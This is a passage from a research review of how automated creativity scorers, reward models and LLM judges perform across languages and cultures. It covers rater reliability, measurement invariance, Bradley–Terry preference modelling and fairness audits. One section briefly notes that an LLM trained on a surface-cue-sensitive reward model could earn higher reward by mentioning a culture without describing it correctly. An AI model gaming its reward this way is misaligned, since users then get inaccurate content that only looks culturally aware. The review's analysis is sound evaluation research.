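The scorer made its largest errors outside English. For stories whose human ratings were more than two standard deviations from the average, it missed by an average of 1.43 points in Spanish, 1.35 in Italian and 0.36 in English. For stories closer to the average, it missed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in every language. There were probably only a handful of extreme stories per language, and some were extremely bad rather than extremely good, but the size of the errors still raises doubts about using the scorer to find the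 best Spanish writers.

### What the eleven-language test left out

Every language in the experiment contributed ratings to the training set, so the results don't show how well the scorer would do in a new language, such as Turkish. The .87 for Polish, for example, comes from a scorer that had already learned from more than a hundred Polish stories with ratings from the same three people. Training on ten languages and testing on the eleventh would be a start, and anyone could try it because Luchini and colleagues have published their data.

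The test also can't put the 11 panels on a common scale. The instructions asked raters to compare the stories with one another, not with an outside standard, and to use the whole range from 1 to 5. Every panel should therefore give an average story a middling score, as in the OECD's rescoring. There are also no anchor responses to link the panels.

A multilingual scorer can make differences in rater strictness harder to notice. If Russian raters are stricter than Polish ones, the scorer can detect a story's language and learn to score Russian stories lower. Its predictions would then match both panels' ratings well, but a researcher who used them to compare Russian and Polish writers would be measuring differences between the raters as well as between the stories.

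All of this concerns one prompt, chosen because it works across languages and cultures. A prompt about a wedding or a school exam might reveal larger differences in what people write and how raters judge it.

### The limit set by rater reliability

Random error in the ratings limits how highly even a perfect scorer can correlate with them. Suppose each panel average is the sum of a true score (the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give) and random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from the true scores. A scorer that returned the true score would correlate with the panel's averages at the square root of the reliability. This limit is .87 for the German story panel, which has a reliability of .75, and .94 for the Polish panel, which has a reliability of .88.

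Dividing a correlation by its limit estimates what it would be without the raters' random error, and this changes the picture of some languages.

| Language | Observed correlation | Limit | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | .87 | .89 | .97 |
| Polish | .87 | .94 | .93 |
| German | .75 | .87 | .87 |
| Dutch | .79 | .93 | .85 |
| Chinese | .72 | .91 | .79 |

The scorer appeared to do worse in German than in Dutch, but much of that difference may come from the German raters' lower agreement. Chinese still has the lowest figure after the correction, so noisy ratings can't be the reason for it. For the German science scorer, Goecke and colleagues estimate a reliability of .742 and hence a limit of .86, which makes their .80 look very good. (They expected each rater to get through about 1,570 answers in two and a half hours, or under six seconds per answer, so some noise was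 to be expected.)

The limit depends on the number of raters as well as their quality. By the standard formula for panel size, a three-person reliability of .75 implies a reliability of only .50 for one rater, which lowers the limit to .71. The same scorer would therefore look much worse against one German rater than against three. This is a problem for fixed benchmarks such as the provisional .70 that Huang and colleagues use, because .70 would be close to the limit for that single rater but mediocre against a large, consistent panel.

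High reliability also doesn't mean the ratings are unbiased. If all three raters on a panel like long stories, their shared preference counts as agreement and raises the limit.

It is not entirely clear which version of the ICC the story experiment used to measure reliability. The main text describes the version that counts differences in rater severity, but for every language except French, an appendix lists the version that ignores them. The version that ignores severity is the right one for calculating the limit on a correlation, but it can't show whether raters were equally strict.

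### Languages with no local ratings in training

Semantic distance needs no ratings, so researchers can apply it in any language a multilingual model covers. In *Multilingual Semantic Distance*, Patterson, Merseal and colleagues gathered 107,672 responses to the alternate uses task from 6,522 people. The data came from 22 labs and covered 12 languages, the 11 from the story experiment plus Farsi.

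The program scored each response by the largest distance between the object and any word in the response. If someone suggested using a box as a seat cushion, for instance, the score would be the distance from "box" to "seat" or to "cushion", whichever was greater. The researchers checked whether people with higher average scores also had higher average human ratings.

The correlations ranged from .23 in Hebrew to .52 in English, with German at .41. They are low for averages, which usually correlate better than single responses. They may also be slightly inflated, because Patterson and colleagues compared two language models and highlighted whichever did better in each language.

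Their other check compared semantic distance scores with questionnaire answers. People with higher scores also tended to report more creative achievements and more openness to experience. The relationships were small to moderate, but about as strong as those for human ratings. This kind of evidence is useful in cross-language work because a strict or eccentric rating panel can't affect it, though people in different countries may also answer questionnaires differently.

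Trained scorers have done much better without local ratings. In *Lost in Translation?*, Zielińska, Organisciak and colleagues (2023) tested Ocsai on more than 6,000 ideas in Polish. In one experiment, 195 people listed uses for a brick, and in another, 404 people listed uses for a brick, a can and a rope. The researchers machine-translated the ideas into English and scored them with versions of Ocsai built on GPT-3 and trained on English responses.

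Ocsai's scores for single ideas correlated with human ratings at .56 to .95, depending on the object and the model. For people's overall performance across the three objects, the correlations were .96 and .98 with two sizes of GPT-3. The results were the same when Ocsai scored the ideas in the original Polish. Its scores also reproduced how human-rated originality changed as people listed more ideas, and how it differed between people told to be creative and people told to produce many ideas.

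These are latent correlations, which remove estimated measurement error. The uncorrected correlations for single ideas ranged from .42 to .72, so Ocsai accounted for between 18% and 52% of the variation in the actual human ratings. That is enough to compare groups of people, but Ocsai could easily give the wrong score to a student's one brilliant idea.

This was a harder test than the story experiment because the Polish ratings were not used in training. But Ocsai's training data very probably included the brick, since it is one of the most common objects in the alternate uses task, and that made the test easier. The Polish raters may also have judged much like the original ones if creativity researchers had trained both. Success would then show that researchers' panels in different countries have similar standards, but it would be weaker evidence about teachers or the public. Two of Ocsai's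 developers co-wrote the paper, so an independent test would be useful.

### Nearly 50,000 German responses

*Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies from five research groups. The data included 49,391 responses from 2,320 people suggesting uses for 15 objects. At least two trained raters had scored each response.

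The researchers compared three scorers. CLAUS, which is based on XLM-RoBERTa, had German responses in its training data. They used a newer, multilingual version of Ocsai, built on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 had no special training and was prompted to rate how novel and how effective each use was. The researchers collected GPT-4's scores in October and November 2024, and all three models are now old.

| Scorer | Correlation, German responses | Correlation, English translations | Likely range in a new study (German) |
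|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUS | .46 | .47 | .36 to .55 |
| GPT-4 | .55 | .54 | .32 to .79 |
| Ocsai | .66 | .60 | .48 to .84 |

The scorer known to have been trained on German data did worst, behind even a general-purpose model never trained to score creativity, so local ratings in the training set do not guarantee good performance. The size of the underlying model may matter more, since XLM-RoBERTa is much smaller than GPT-4, and Ocsai combines a large model with special training.

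All three fell well short of .80. The German raters were reliable, with ICCs from .79 to .90 in the eight studies, which limits the correlation to about .89 to .95, so random error explains little of the shortfall. The people, the raters, the instructions and some of the objects were new as well as the language, so the language may not explain the whole drop. Saretzki and colleagues also point out that the correlations of .80 or more came from held-back responses within the same English dataset. Finding out how much of the drop is due to German would require running the same scorers on new English studies.

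The correlations varied more between studies and objects within German than the story scorer's did between 11 languages. Ocsai's correlation was .91 for a brick in one study but .43 for car tyres in another, or .18 when it scored the translations. Saretzki and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the participants' age, the instructions and the number of obviously uncreative responses, which are easy for both people and programs to score. The overall figure of .66 is therefore not a reliable guide for a researcher who plans to use a different object.

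Some of Ocsai's scores were also rather coarse. It gave 38% of the German responses a score of exactly 2.3, and 94% of its scores for the translations were exactly 1, 2 or 3. It also scored uses for a brick and a knife consistently lower than uses for other objects. The main analysis adjusts for differences between objects, so this doesn't reduce the correlations in the table. In a real test, though, a student given the brick or the knife would be at a disadvantage.

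For the five studies with at least three human raters, the researchers treated each scorer as an additional member of the panel. Ocsai's scores for the German responses followed the panel's total more closely than the average human rater's did (.80 against .74), but CLAUS was the weakest rater in four of the five studies. Saretzki and colleagues conclude that an LLM can replace a single rater but should not necessarily replace the panel. That seems right, and a team that can afford only two local raters could use an LLM as the third.

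### A perfect correlation and a missed pass mark

Suppose a panel in a new country rates five responses, and an imported scorer rates them too.

| Response | Local rating | Scorer | Passes with local raters (3 or more) | Passes with the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | No | No |
| B | 2 | 1.7 | No | No |
| C | 3 | 2.3 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | 2.9 | Yes | No |
| E | 5 | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |

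As with the four uses for a brick, the correlation is 1, because the score is always 0.5 plus 0.6 times the local rating. This time, though, the average score is also 0.7 points too low, and the scorer passes one response where local raters would pass three. Because the error is so regular, a team with some local ratings could correct it by recalibrating the scorer.

The same fault can also distort a comparison between countries. Suppose five responses from the scorer's home country are also rated from 1 to 5, and the scorer reproduces those ratings exactly. Suppose too that the two panels are equally strict, so the two sets of responses are equally good. The average score is still 3.0 in the home country and 2.3 in the new one. Yet the correlation between scores and ratings across all ten responses is .93, which most researchers would consider good enough to publish.

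This matters for PISA's comparisons of countries. Primi and colleagues' 2026 review reports correlations of .70 to .85 between automated and human scores across languages and types of task. In its case study of a PISA task called Book Covers, the AI scores converged with human ones and were about as reliable as traditional scoring. This is encouraging for a test that collects answers in dozens of languages. But a scorer can show this kind of agreement, like the .93 in the example, and still be too harsh on one country. To rule that out, the OECD would need the average error for each country and language, and rating panels whose severity it had already compared.

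The OECD's rescoring of the 2022 answers has produced a large set of local ratings that could be used to train and test scorers. But each national team aimed for a similar spread of scores, so a scorer that matched those ratings perfectly might make the countries look more alike than they are.

### When group averages are comparable

Psychologists have a formal test for whether a score means the same in two groups, called measurement invariance. It applies to tests with several items, and it starts from a simple equation for each item:

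expected score = intercept + loading × originality

Originality here means the ability that all the items are supposed to measure. An item's loading is how much a person's score on it rises with that ability. Its intercept is the expected score of someone whose originality is zero, and researchers usually set zero at the average of one group. They then check three conditions, each stricter than the last.

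**Configural invariance** means that the same sets of items reflect a shared ability in both groups. It fails if, for example, naming uses for a brick and naming uses for a rope reflect one ability in one country but two unrelated abilities in another.

**Metric invariance** also requires equal loadings. It fails if one extra unit of originality adds half a point to the rope score in one country but a fifth of a point in the other. Without it, researchers can't safely compare how strongly originality relates to other measures, such as school grades, in the two countries.

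**Scalar invariance** also requires equal intercepts, so that equally original people get the same expected score on every item. Comparing group averages depends on it.

Here is an invented example with American and Chinese students who are equally original.

| Item | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a brick | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Uses for a rope | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Uses for a box | 2.6 | 2.0 |
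| All three | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The Chinese students appear to be 0.2 points less original, but the whole difference comes from the box item. Perhaps some clever uses for a box are common in China, or the scorer has learned to score them too low. Either way, the intercepts are equal for two items but not for the third, a pattern called partial scalar invariance. The researchers can let the intercept for the box item differ between the groups and base the comparison on the other two items.

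Huang and colleagues describe a comparison of American and Chinese students in which fluency, the number of ideas a student produced, showed scalar invariance, but originality showed it only partially. This makes sense, because counting ideas requires hardly any judgement. Huang and colleagues call the result direct evidence that originality scores are not interchangeable between cultures, and I agree for simple averages. A comparison based on the items that work alike in both groups might still be fair, and we can't tell from the result whether the items, the raters or the scoring method caused the difference.

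Like the Rasch model without shared responses, the invariance test can't distinguish a strict panel from weaker responses. It detects items that are out of line with the others, so it misses a bias that affects all items equally. If the panel or the scorer takes 0.3 points off every Chinese response, whatever the object, the result is full scalar invariance and a lower Chinese average.

A high correlation in each language is even weaker evidence. The scorer in the pass-mark example had the equivalent of a wrong loading and a wrong intercept.

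### Why like-for-like comparisons are scarce

To measure how much worse a scorer performs in a new language, researchers would have to compare the same tool in both languages on the same task, with panels of human raters of similar quality. Huang and colleagues reviewed 104 papers published up to June 2026 and conclude that such comparisons are largely absent. Agreement with human raters has tended to be lower outside a tool's training language, but Huang and colleagues advise reading this as a lack of evidence rather than a proven decline.

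The Polish and German tests of Ocsai described above used different versions of it, as well as different objects and statistics, so we can't conclude that it works better in Polish. The story experiment kept the tool, prompt and instructions the same, but the writers and raters changed with the language, and English had about six times as much training data as any other language.

In Saretzki and colleagues' data, each scorer rated the same ideas in German and in English translation. GPT-4's two sets of scores correlated at .81 and Ocsai's at .72. If the scorers had judged only the ideas, the two sets should have been nearly identical, apart from translation errors. A student who checked 1,000 of the translations found only 2.4% of them inappropriate, so the wording or the language evidently affected the scores.

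It isn't clear how much translation affected the scores, though, because the researchers also noticed that scores could change over time and with the number of responses scored at once. Scoring the German text twice would have shown how consistent GPT-4's and Ocsai's scores are when nothing has changed, and only a drop in agreement below that level could be attributed to translation.

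## Preference data, reward models and LLM judges across cultures

Training a reward model on choices between two answers, instead of on ratings, removes the problem of some annotators rating more strictly than others, since a harsh annotator and a lenient one can still choose the same answer. It doesn't resolve disagreements about which answer is better.

### From choices to rewards

The formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores, or rewards, a and b. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of two points gives 88% and a lead of three points gives 95%.

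Suppose the model gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.7, and the annotator picks A. The formula gives that choice a probability of only 38%. Training then raises A's reward and lowers B's, in proportion to the remaining 62%. If the probability had been 95%, the correction would have been about a twelfth as strong.

When many annotators compare the same two answers, some of these corrections widen the gap between the scores and others narrow it. They balance when the formula's output equals the share of annotators who chose A. If 80% chose A, the gap settles at ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 points.

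Unlike a rating, a choice doesn't record how strongly the annotator felt, so eighty people who slightly prefer one answer outweigh twenty who strongly prefer the other.

### Why one reward can't fit two groups

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a cousin. Answer A tells them plainly to refuse, and answer B suggests ways to help without giving offence. In one group of annotators 90% choose A, and in another 90% choose B. A's reward would have to be 2.2 points higher than B's to match the first group and 2.2 points lower to match the second. One pair of rewards can't match both groups, however large the model is and however many annotators the developer hires.

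The gap that the model learns depends on the mix of annotators.

| Annotators from the first group | All choices for A | Learned lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.05 |

If the groups are equal in size, the two answers get the same reward, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart, so the rewards don't reveal the disagreement. If the first group makes 60% of the choices, the model predicts a 58% chance of choosing A for everyone, which is far off for both groups. If the developer has the LLM give whichever answer scores higher, everyone gets A, although 42% of the choices went to B.

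A reward model takes both the request and the answer as input, so it can learn to score answers differently when the request is in Korean. That helps only if the request reveals the user's group, and a Nigerian and an American may type the same question in English.

### Does an annotator's background predict the choice?

The example assumes that preferences divide by group. Three datasets from 2023 and 2024 let researchers check, because they record who the annotators were.

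*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 annotations on four language tasks. The 1,484 annotators reported their gender, race, age, occupation and education, according to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which reuses their ratings of offensiveness and politeness. Pei and Jurgens found that annotators' backgrounds influenced their decisions across the four tasks. They argue that on the more subjective tasks, the resulting disagreements are valid differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

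*DICES Dataset* (2023) covers the safety of chatbot replies. *SimBench* (2025) describes one part of it, which contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters were balanced between the US and India and between men and women, and each question drew 72 answers on average. That is a lot for this field, but with about 36 raters per country, a gap of 20 percentage points between Americans and Indians on any one conversation could easily be chance.

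*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the closest of the three to the data used to train a reward model. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from many countries, and they included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Each rating links to the rater's profile. The researchers set no guidelines for what makes a good answer, and they sought out value-laden topics on which cultures disagree.

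A more recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 choices from 550 people on 2,262 dilemmas, with ten people answering each. Each dilemma offers one action that shows a trait, such as empathy, and one that doesn't. In one dilemma, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being just as afraid. The support rate is the share of choices that went to the action showing the trait.

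| Trait | England | US | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% |

Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with 47% support for the empathetic action among people under 35 and 41% among those aged 45 to 54.

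One reason for the stability is that only about 7% of the choices came from people outside the US and England. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether culture matters.

The measure is probably a bigger reason, because a support rate averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If Americans favoured candour with a boss and restraint with a parent, and the English favoured the reverse, the two groups would disagree about every such dilemma and still have the same support rate. The figures are evidence against one group generally favouring empathy or caution more than another. But a reward model learns from particular cases, and the averages don't show whether the groups agreed on those.

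The effect of background also depends on the type of task. Taubenfeld and colleagues had an LLM write some of the dilemmas so that one action was clearly preferable, which leaves little room for background to matter. The PRISM researchers, by contrast, deliberately sought controversy.

Both kinds of result can be true of the same data. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another find a message offensive. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation in individual answers, so it barely helps predict what one person will say. Yet a company that hired only the first group would train its reward model on ten more "offensive" labels per hundred ratings than a company that hired only the second.

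The loss of disagreement between individuals may be greater in practice. On dilemmas that divided the annotators evenly, an average of more than 91% of an LLM's repeated answers recommended the same action. Across ten LLMs from different families, the figure was still above 83%. Training on a single reward could produce this uniformity, but the experiment did not test the cause.

### Testing reward models in ten cultures

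*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each tied to one language. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use such as idioms. For each question, the reward model has to give the highest score to the right answer out of four, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

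Leading LLMs wrote CARB's right answers using reference material about the culture, and LLMs wrote the wrong answers using deliberately mismatched material. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time. So CARB mostly tests whether a reward model recognises documented customs and opinions, which isn't quite the same as choosing what local people would choose.

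The table compares the average of the ten best models with two of those models, Qwen3-235B and Skywork. Qwen3-235B is a general-purpose LLM prompted to act as a judge, and Skywork is a conventional reward model that outputs only a number.

| Culture, by language | Average of the ten best | Qwen3-235B | Skywork (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80.5 | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Chinese | 76.6 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
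| Japanese | 75.9 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| Korean | 74.6 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Thai | 74.4 | 79.8 | 73.6 |
| Russian | 73.4 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Vietnamese | 71.9 | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| English | 71.6 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Spanish | 70.9 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Arabic | 67.5 | 69.9 | 67.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that models scored higher in languages with more available text. English was an exception, with the third-lowest average score across the ten best models. These models surely know at least as much about the English-speaking world as about Thailand. But the questions differ between cultures, and some of the English ones had right and wrong answers that were hard to tell apart. A low score for Arabic could therefore mean weak knowledge, hard questions or both.

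Comparing models on the same questions is safer. Zhang and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a small LLM, and reward models with higher CARB scores produced LLMs that did better on other cultural tests. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in those results, while an older benchmark of translated general questions explained less than 10%. But GPT-4o graded some of the cultural tests, so part of the link may reflect preferences that LLMs share.

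They also tested whether the models relied on surface cues by editing 100 answers from each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). One edit changed the custom described but kept the name of the culture. The other edits kept the custom but removed the name, switched the language or reworded the sentence. A sound reward model's score should change a lot after the first edit and little after the others. This was true of three of the ten models. The scores of the other seven changed more when the name, language or wording changed than when the custom did. An LLM trained on such a model could earn a higher reward by mentioning Chinese culture more often, without describing it correctly.

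Zhang and colleagues then trained judges to write down culture-specific criteria before giving a verdict. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62.6 to 78.8, and a 32-billion-parameter model from 71.4 to 84.3. The best untrained model scored 76.0. But most of the smaller model's gain may come from the training data. When the researchers retrained a rival method on comparable data, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5, about three points below the smaller model's.

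### LLM judges against local people

Seven of the ten best models on CARB were general-purpose LLMs acting as judges, and developers increasingly use such judges in place of people. Three studies compared LLM judges with annotators from the countries concerned. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) covers whether an AI in a short scene is behaving badly, *JuICE* (2026) covers cultural mistakes in longer texts, and *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures.

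| Study | Judges' task | Agreement among local people | Judges' agreement with them | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayad and colleagues | Say whether an AI shows a behaviour such as stereotyping | Kappa from .10 (France) to .54 (Nigeria) | Kappa up to .63 with the majority | Flattening differences between countries |
| *JuICE* | Mark cultural and language errors in a text | A second person confirmed 64% to 87% of errors | F1 up to .51 | Missing connotations and omissions |
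| Lee and colleagues | Rate images from 1 to 5 | Alpha of .86 (US) and .74 (China) | Kappa up to .27 with the closer panel | Avoiding low ratings |

Alpha, like kappa, is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of marked errors that are real with the share of real errors that the judge marked.

**Scenes from 12 countries.** Ayad and colleagues recruited 60 people, five for each of 12 countries. Each person read 31 scenes in English and labelled whether the AI was encouraging a delusion, partly encouraging one or not encouraging one. In a scene set in the Philippines, someone believes in *usog*, a folk explanation for illness, and the AI offers to help keep a log of symptoms.

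The judges' .63 can't be compared directly with the annotators' overall .28, because the .28 measures agreement between individual annotators and the .63 measures a judge's agreement with the majority of five. A majority varies less than individual ratings do, so it is easier to agree with.

The 12 panels gave the same majority label on only one of 11 underlying questions. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for instance, were stricter about scenes that invoked a stereotype. Ayad and colleagues conclude that perceptions vary by culture and that the judges smooth this variation out. They may be right, but an LLM wrote a separate version of every scene for each country, so the panels never labelled the same text. And where five people agree as weakly as they did in France, another five could easily have produced a different majority, so some of the variation that the judges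 smoothed out was probably noise.

**Errors that only locals notice.** The 1,050 texts in *JuICE* are closer to the kind scored for creativity. They are stories, brainstormed ideas and pieces of advice that LLMs wrote about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the local languages. Two of the 44 native speakers and two LLMs independently marked the errors in each text. The answer key includes only the 7,470 errors that every person who checked them agreed on.

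A detail can seem wrong to readers from the culture it describes even when an encyclopedia could not correct it. One Indonesian story uses the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but to Indonesian readers a sudden smell of jasmine suggests funerals and spirits. In another text, a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, where a Korean reader would expect a beer. A method that checked each cultural claim against Wikipedia reached an F1 of only .20, and .12 when it used Google Search.

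The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors in the key, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because LLMs had helped to find the errors in the key. In the Bengali texts, Gemini 3 Pro had marked more than nine possible errors per text, and the human annotators about three. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six best judges found 36% to 72% of ordinary mistakes in language, but only 19% to 31% of cases where a text left out something essential about the culture.

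Annotators also disputed errors marked by other people more often than those marked by LLMs. For the American texts, their approval averaged 64% for errors that the other annotator had marked and at least 84% for those that an LLM had marked. This suggests that the errors LLMs miss are partly matters of opinion. The annotators also weren't typical of their countries. Most were recruited through universities, 80% of the Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older people or Bangladeshi women might object to different details.

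The jasmine example is worrying for creativity scoring because an LLM judge, besides preferring AI-written stories, could give a high mark for atmosphere to an image that ruins it for the people the story is about.

Lee and colleagues used 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half mainland Chinese. Five annotators from each country, all familiar with both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each image. Such judgments can differ by culture. Convenience store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but a fresh, reliable meal to many Chinese people.

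The two panels' average ratings correlated at −.12, compared with .97 for the drawings of triangles, rectangles and circles. The panels agreed on which culture each image showed, so they were not simply misreading the pictures. On average, the American panel rated the American images 2.2 points above the Chinese ones, and the Chinese panel rated the Chinese images 0.85 points above the American ones. The researchers wrote the questions to be contestable, so the −.12 correlation shows that two reliable panels can diverge this far but is not an estimate of how far they usually do.

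Six LLM judges, three American and three Chinese, rated the same images and almost never gave a 1 or a 2. On the 213 images that the American panel rated 2 or lower on average, only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings were that low. For Chinese images, the judges' ratings differed from the American panel's by 1.83 points on average and from the Chinese panel's by 0.94.

That apparent preference for Chinese taste could come from a general tendency to avoid low ratings. Suppose a judge gives every image a 3.5. If Americans rate a Chinese dish 2 and Chinese people rate it 4, the judge is 1.5 points off the American rating and 0.5 off the Chinese one, without favouring either culture. The same judge would look pro-American on a set of images that Americans liked and Chinese people disliked.

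Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a separate cultural lean remains, because instructing the judges to answer as Americans did not remove it. This argument is not fully convincing, because even with that instruction, at most 27% of the ratings for those 213 images were a 1 or a 2. The reluctance therefore persisted and could explain the remaining lean.

Two obvious remedies did little to help. The judges' country of origin shifted the balance between the two panels by only about 0.1 points, so a developer can't fix the problem by picking a local model. Showing the judges five rated examples made them give more 5s, hardly changed the number of low ratings, and moved them further from the American panel on the Chinese images. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each panel separately, which seems right because pooling two panels like these would produce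 an average that matches neither panel's views.

### Regional annotation in Pluralis

Separate panels require local annotators in every country, as in *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark covering Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. It has 6,448 prompts in eight languages, each combining a short text with an image. For example, "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock is harmless in most places, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

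Regional teams wrote the prompts in English, starting from local law, religion and custom instead of adapting an American list. Native speakers then translated them without machine translation. The Korean team also made polite and casual versions. Three bilingual annotators who had lived in the country judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately for a sample of the chatbots' responses, so advice to give the clock could count as safe but inappropriate.

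Companies supplied paid annotators in India and Singapore, while volunteers annotated in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. In Korea, a company handled the English prompts and the project's research partners handled the Korean ones. Agreement (alpha) in Korea was above .9 for the English prompts and about .5 for the Korean ones. Because different people annotated the two sets, the lower agreement could come from the annotators rather than from subtler questions in the Korean prompts. Alpha was above .9 in Bangladesh and Singapore, and between .35 and .65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan.

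Demographic records for the annotators are uneven. In India, the supplier's lists included age, gender, religion and location for all 12 annotators. For Singapore and the paid Korean group, the project relied on a voluntary survey after the work ended, and only 34 of 107 contributors replied. The supplier did not ask the Singaporeans about religion, although the annotators had to judge religious taboos.

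The panels would have had gaps even if the records had been complete. All the Hindi and Tamil annotators in India were Hindu. Singapore had Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese one, although people of Chinese descent are the country's largest ethnic group. A label of "inappropriate in Singapore" therefore leaves out most Singaporeans' views, and a judge trained on it would too.

Parrish and colleagues built an LLM judge from several models and tuned it on the annotators' labels. On chatbots that seldom broke the rules, it still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found. They recommend it for sorting and analysing responses, with people making the final decisions.

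Prompts that depended on nuances of language and dialect were among the most likely to draw inappropriate responses. These are chatbot failures, but a reward model could make them worse. If annotators rarely see good answers in a dialect, or mark them down as careless, the model can learn to penalize the dialect itself. Researchers could test for this by writing the same answers in the standard language and in the dialect, asking speakers of the dialect to confirm that the two versions are equally good, and comparing the rewards.

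## Checking whether scores are fair across groups

Testing companies have compared human and machine scores group by group since at least 1999, because they use machines to help score real exams. Most of their methods also work for creativity scorers and LLM judges. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the ideas behind these methods to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers first tried to define a biased test mathematically. They never agreed on a definition, and today's checks can give conflicting results on the same data.

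### Before any comparison

The auditor should name the groups before seeing any results, because a badly chosen group can hide the cause of a problem. ETS's e-rater program scored essays for the GRE, the graduate admissions test, 0.68 standard deviations higher than human raters did for people in mainland China, but slightly lower for people in Taiwan. An auditor who combined the two groups as "Chinese speakers" would have found a difference of about 0.57 and probably attributed it to their shared language.

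Which scoring errors matter most depends on how the scores are used. If a school admits everyone who scores 3 or more, errors near 3 do the most harm. A ministry comparing countries can tolerate many errors on individual responses, as long as they cancel out in each country's average.

The next step is for local raters to score a sample of responses from every group without knowing the writer's group or the machine's score. If each group has its own panel, the panels also need to rate some shared responses, since otherwise a strict panel makes the machine look lenient. Essay researchers can practise on public data. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a set of around 24,000 human-scored essays by US school students, which includes each writer's race, gender, economic disadvantage and status as an English learner.

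### Five checks

| Check | What it compares | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | The groups' average machine scores | It can't separate bias from real differences in the work |
| Agreement within each group | Machine and human scores, one group at a time | A correlation misses a constant error, and it falls if a group's work is all of similar quality |
| Standardised difference | A group's average machine score and its average human score | It can flag a scorer that treats everyone alike |
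| Error at equal human score | Machine scores for responses with the same human score | Random error in the human ratings can look like bias |
| Differential item functioning (DIF) | Scores on one item for people of equal ability | It misses a bias that affects every item |

The standardised difference is the machine average minus the human average, divided by a standard deviation. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, which divides by the standard deviation of the human scores or by one pooled from the human and machine scores. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) uses a version that first converts both sets of scores to a common scale. With this second version, a scorer that takes half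 a point off everybody shows no difference for any group, so anyone reporting the difference should state which version they used.

DIF analysis starts by matching people on ability. To check the box item in a five-item creativity test, a researcher could group students by their total on the other four items. If students with the same total average 2.5 on the box item in one country and 2.1 in another, the item shows DIF. The Mantel test combines such comparisons across all the totals. Logistic regression tests whether a student's group helps predict the item score after accounting for ability. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) explains that DIF became the preferred method because it adjusts for ability, unlike a comparison of group averages.

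Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis needs enough items to match people by ability. Broer, Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Ensuring the Fairness of GRE Writing Prompts*, applied three DIF techniques to the GRE's essay questions. Each person writes only two essays, so when one is being checked, only the other is left to estimate ability from. Robin (2014), in *Fairness and Group Performance on the GRE revised General Test*, describes this limit as a challenge and reports that no question showed enough DIF to need removing. A creativity test with two tasks has the same problem.

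Like a test of measurement invariance, DIF analysis doesn't show whether the item, the raters or the scoring model caused the difference. Running the analysis on both the human and machine scores for the same responses would help, because DIF that appears only in the machine scores points to the scoring model. According to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), the developers of the Duolingo English Test treat its scoring models like raters and check whether each model is harsher or more lenient towards a gender or first-language group after controlling for the quality of the responses.

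### What a difference of −0.22 means

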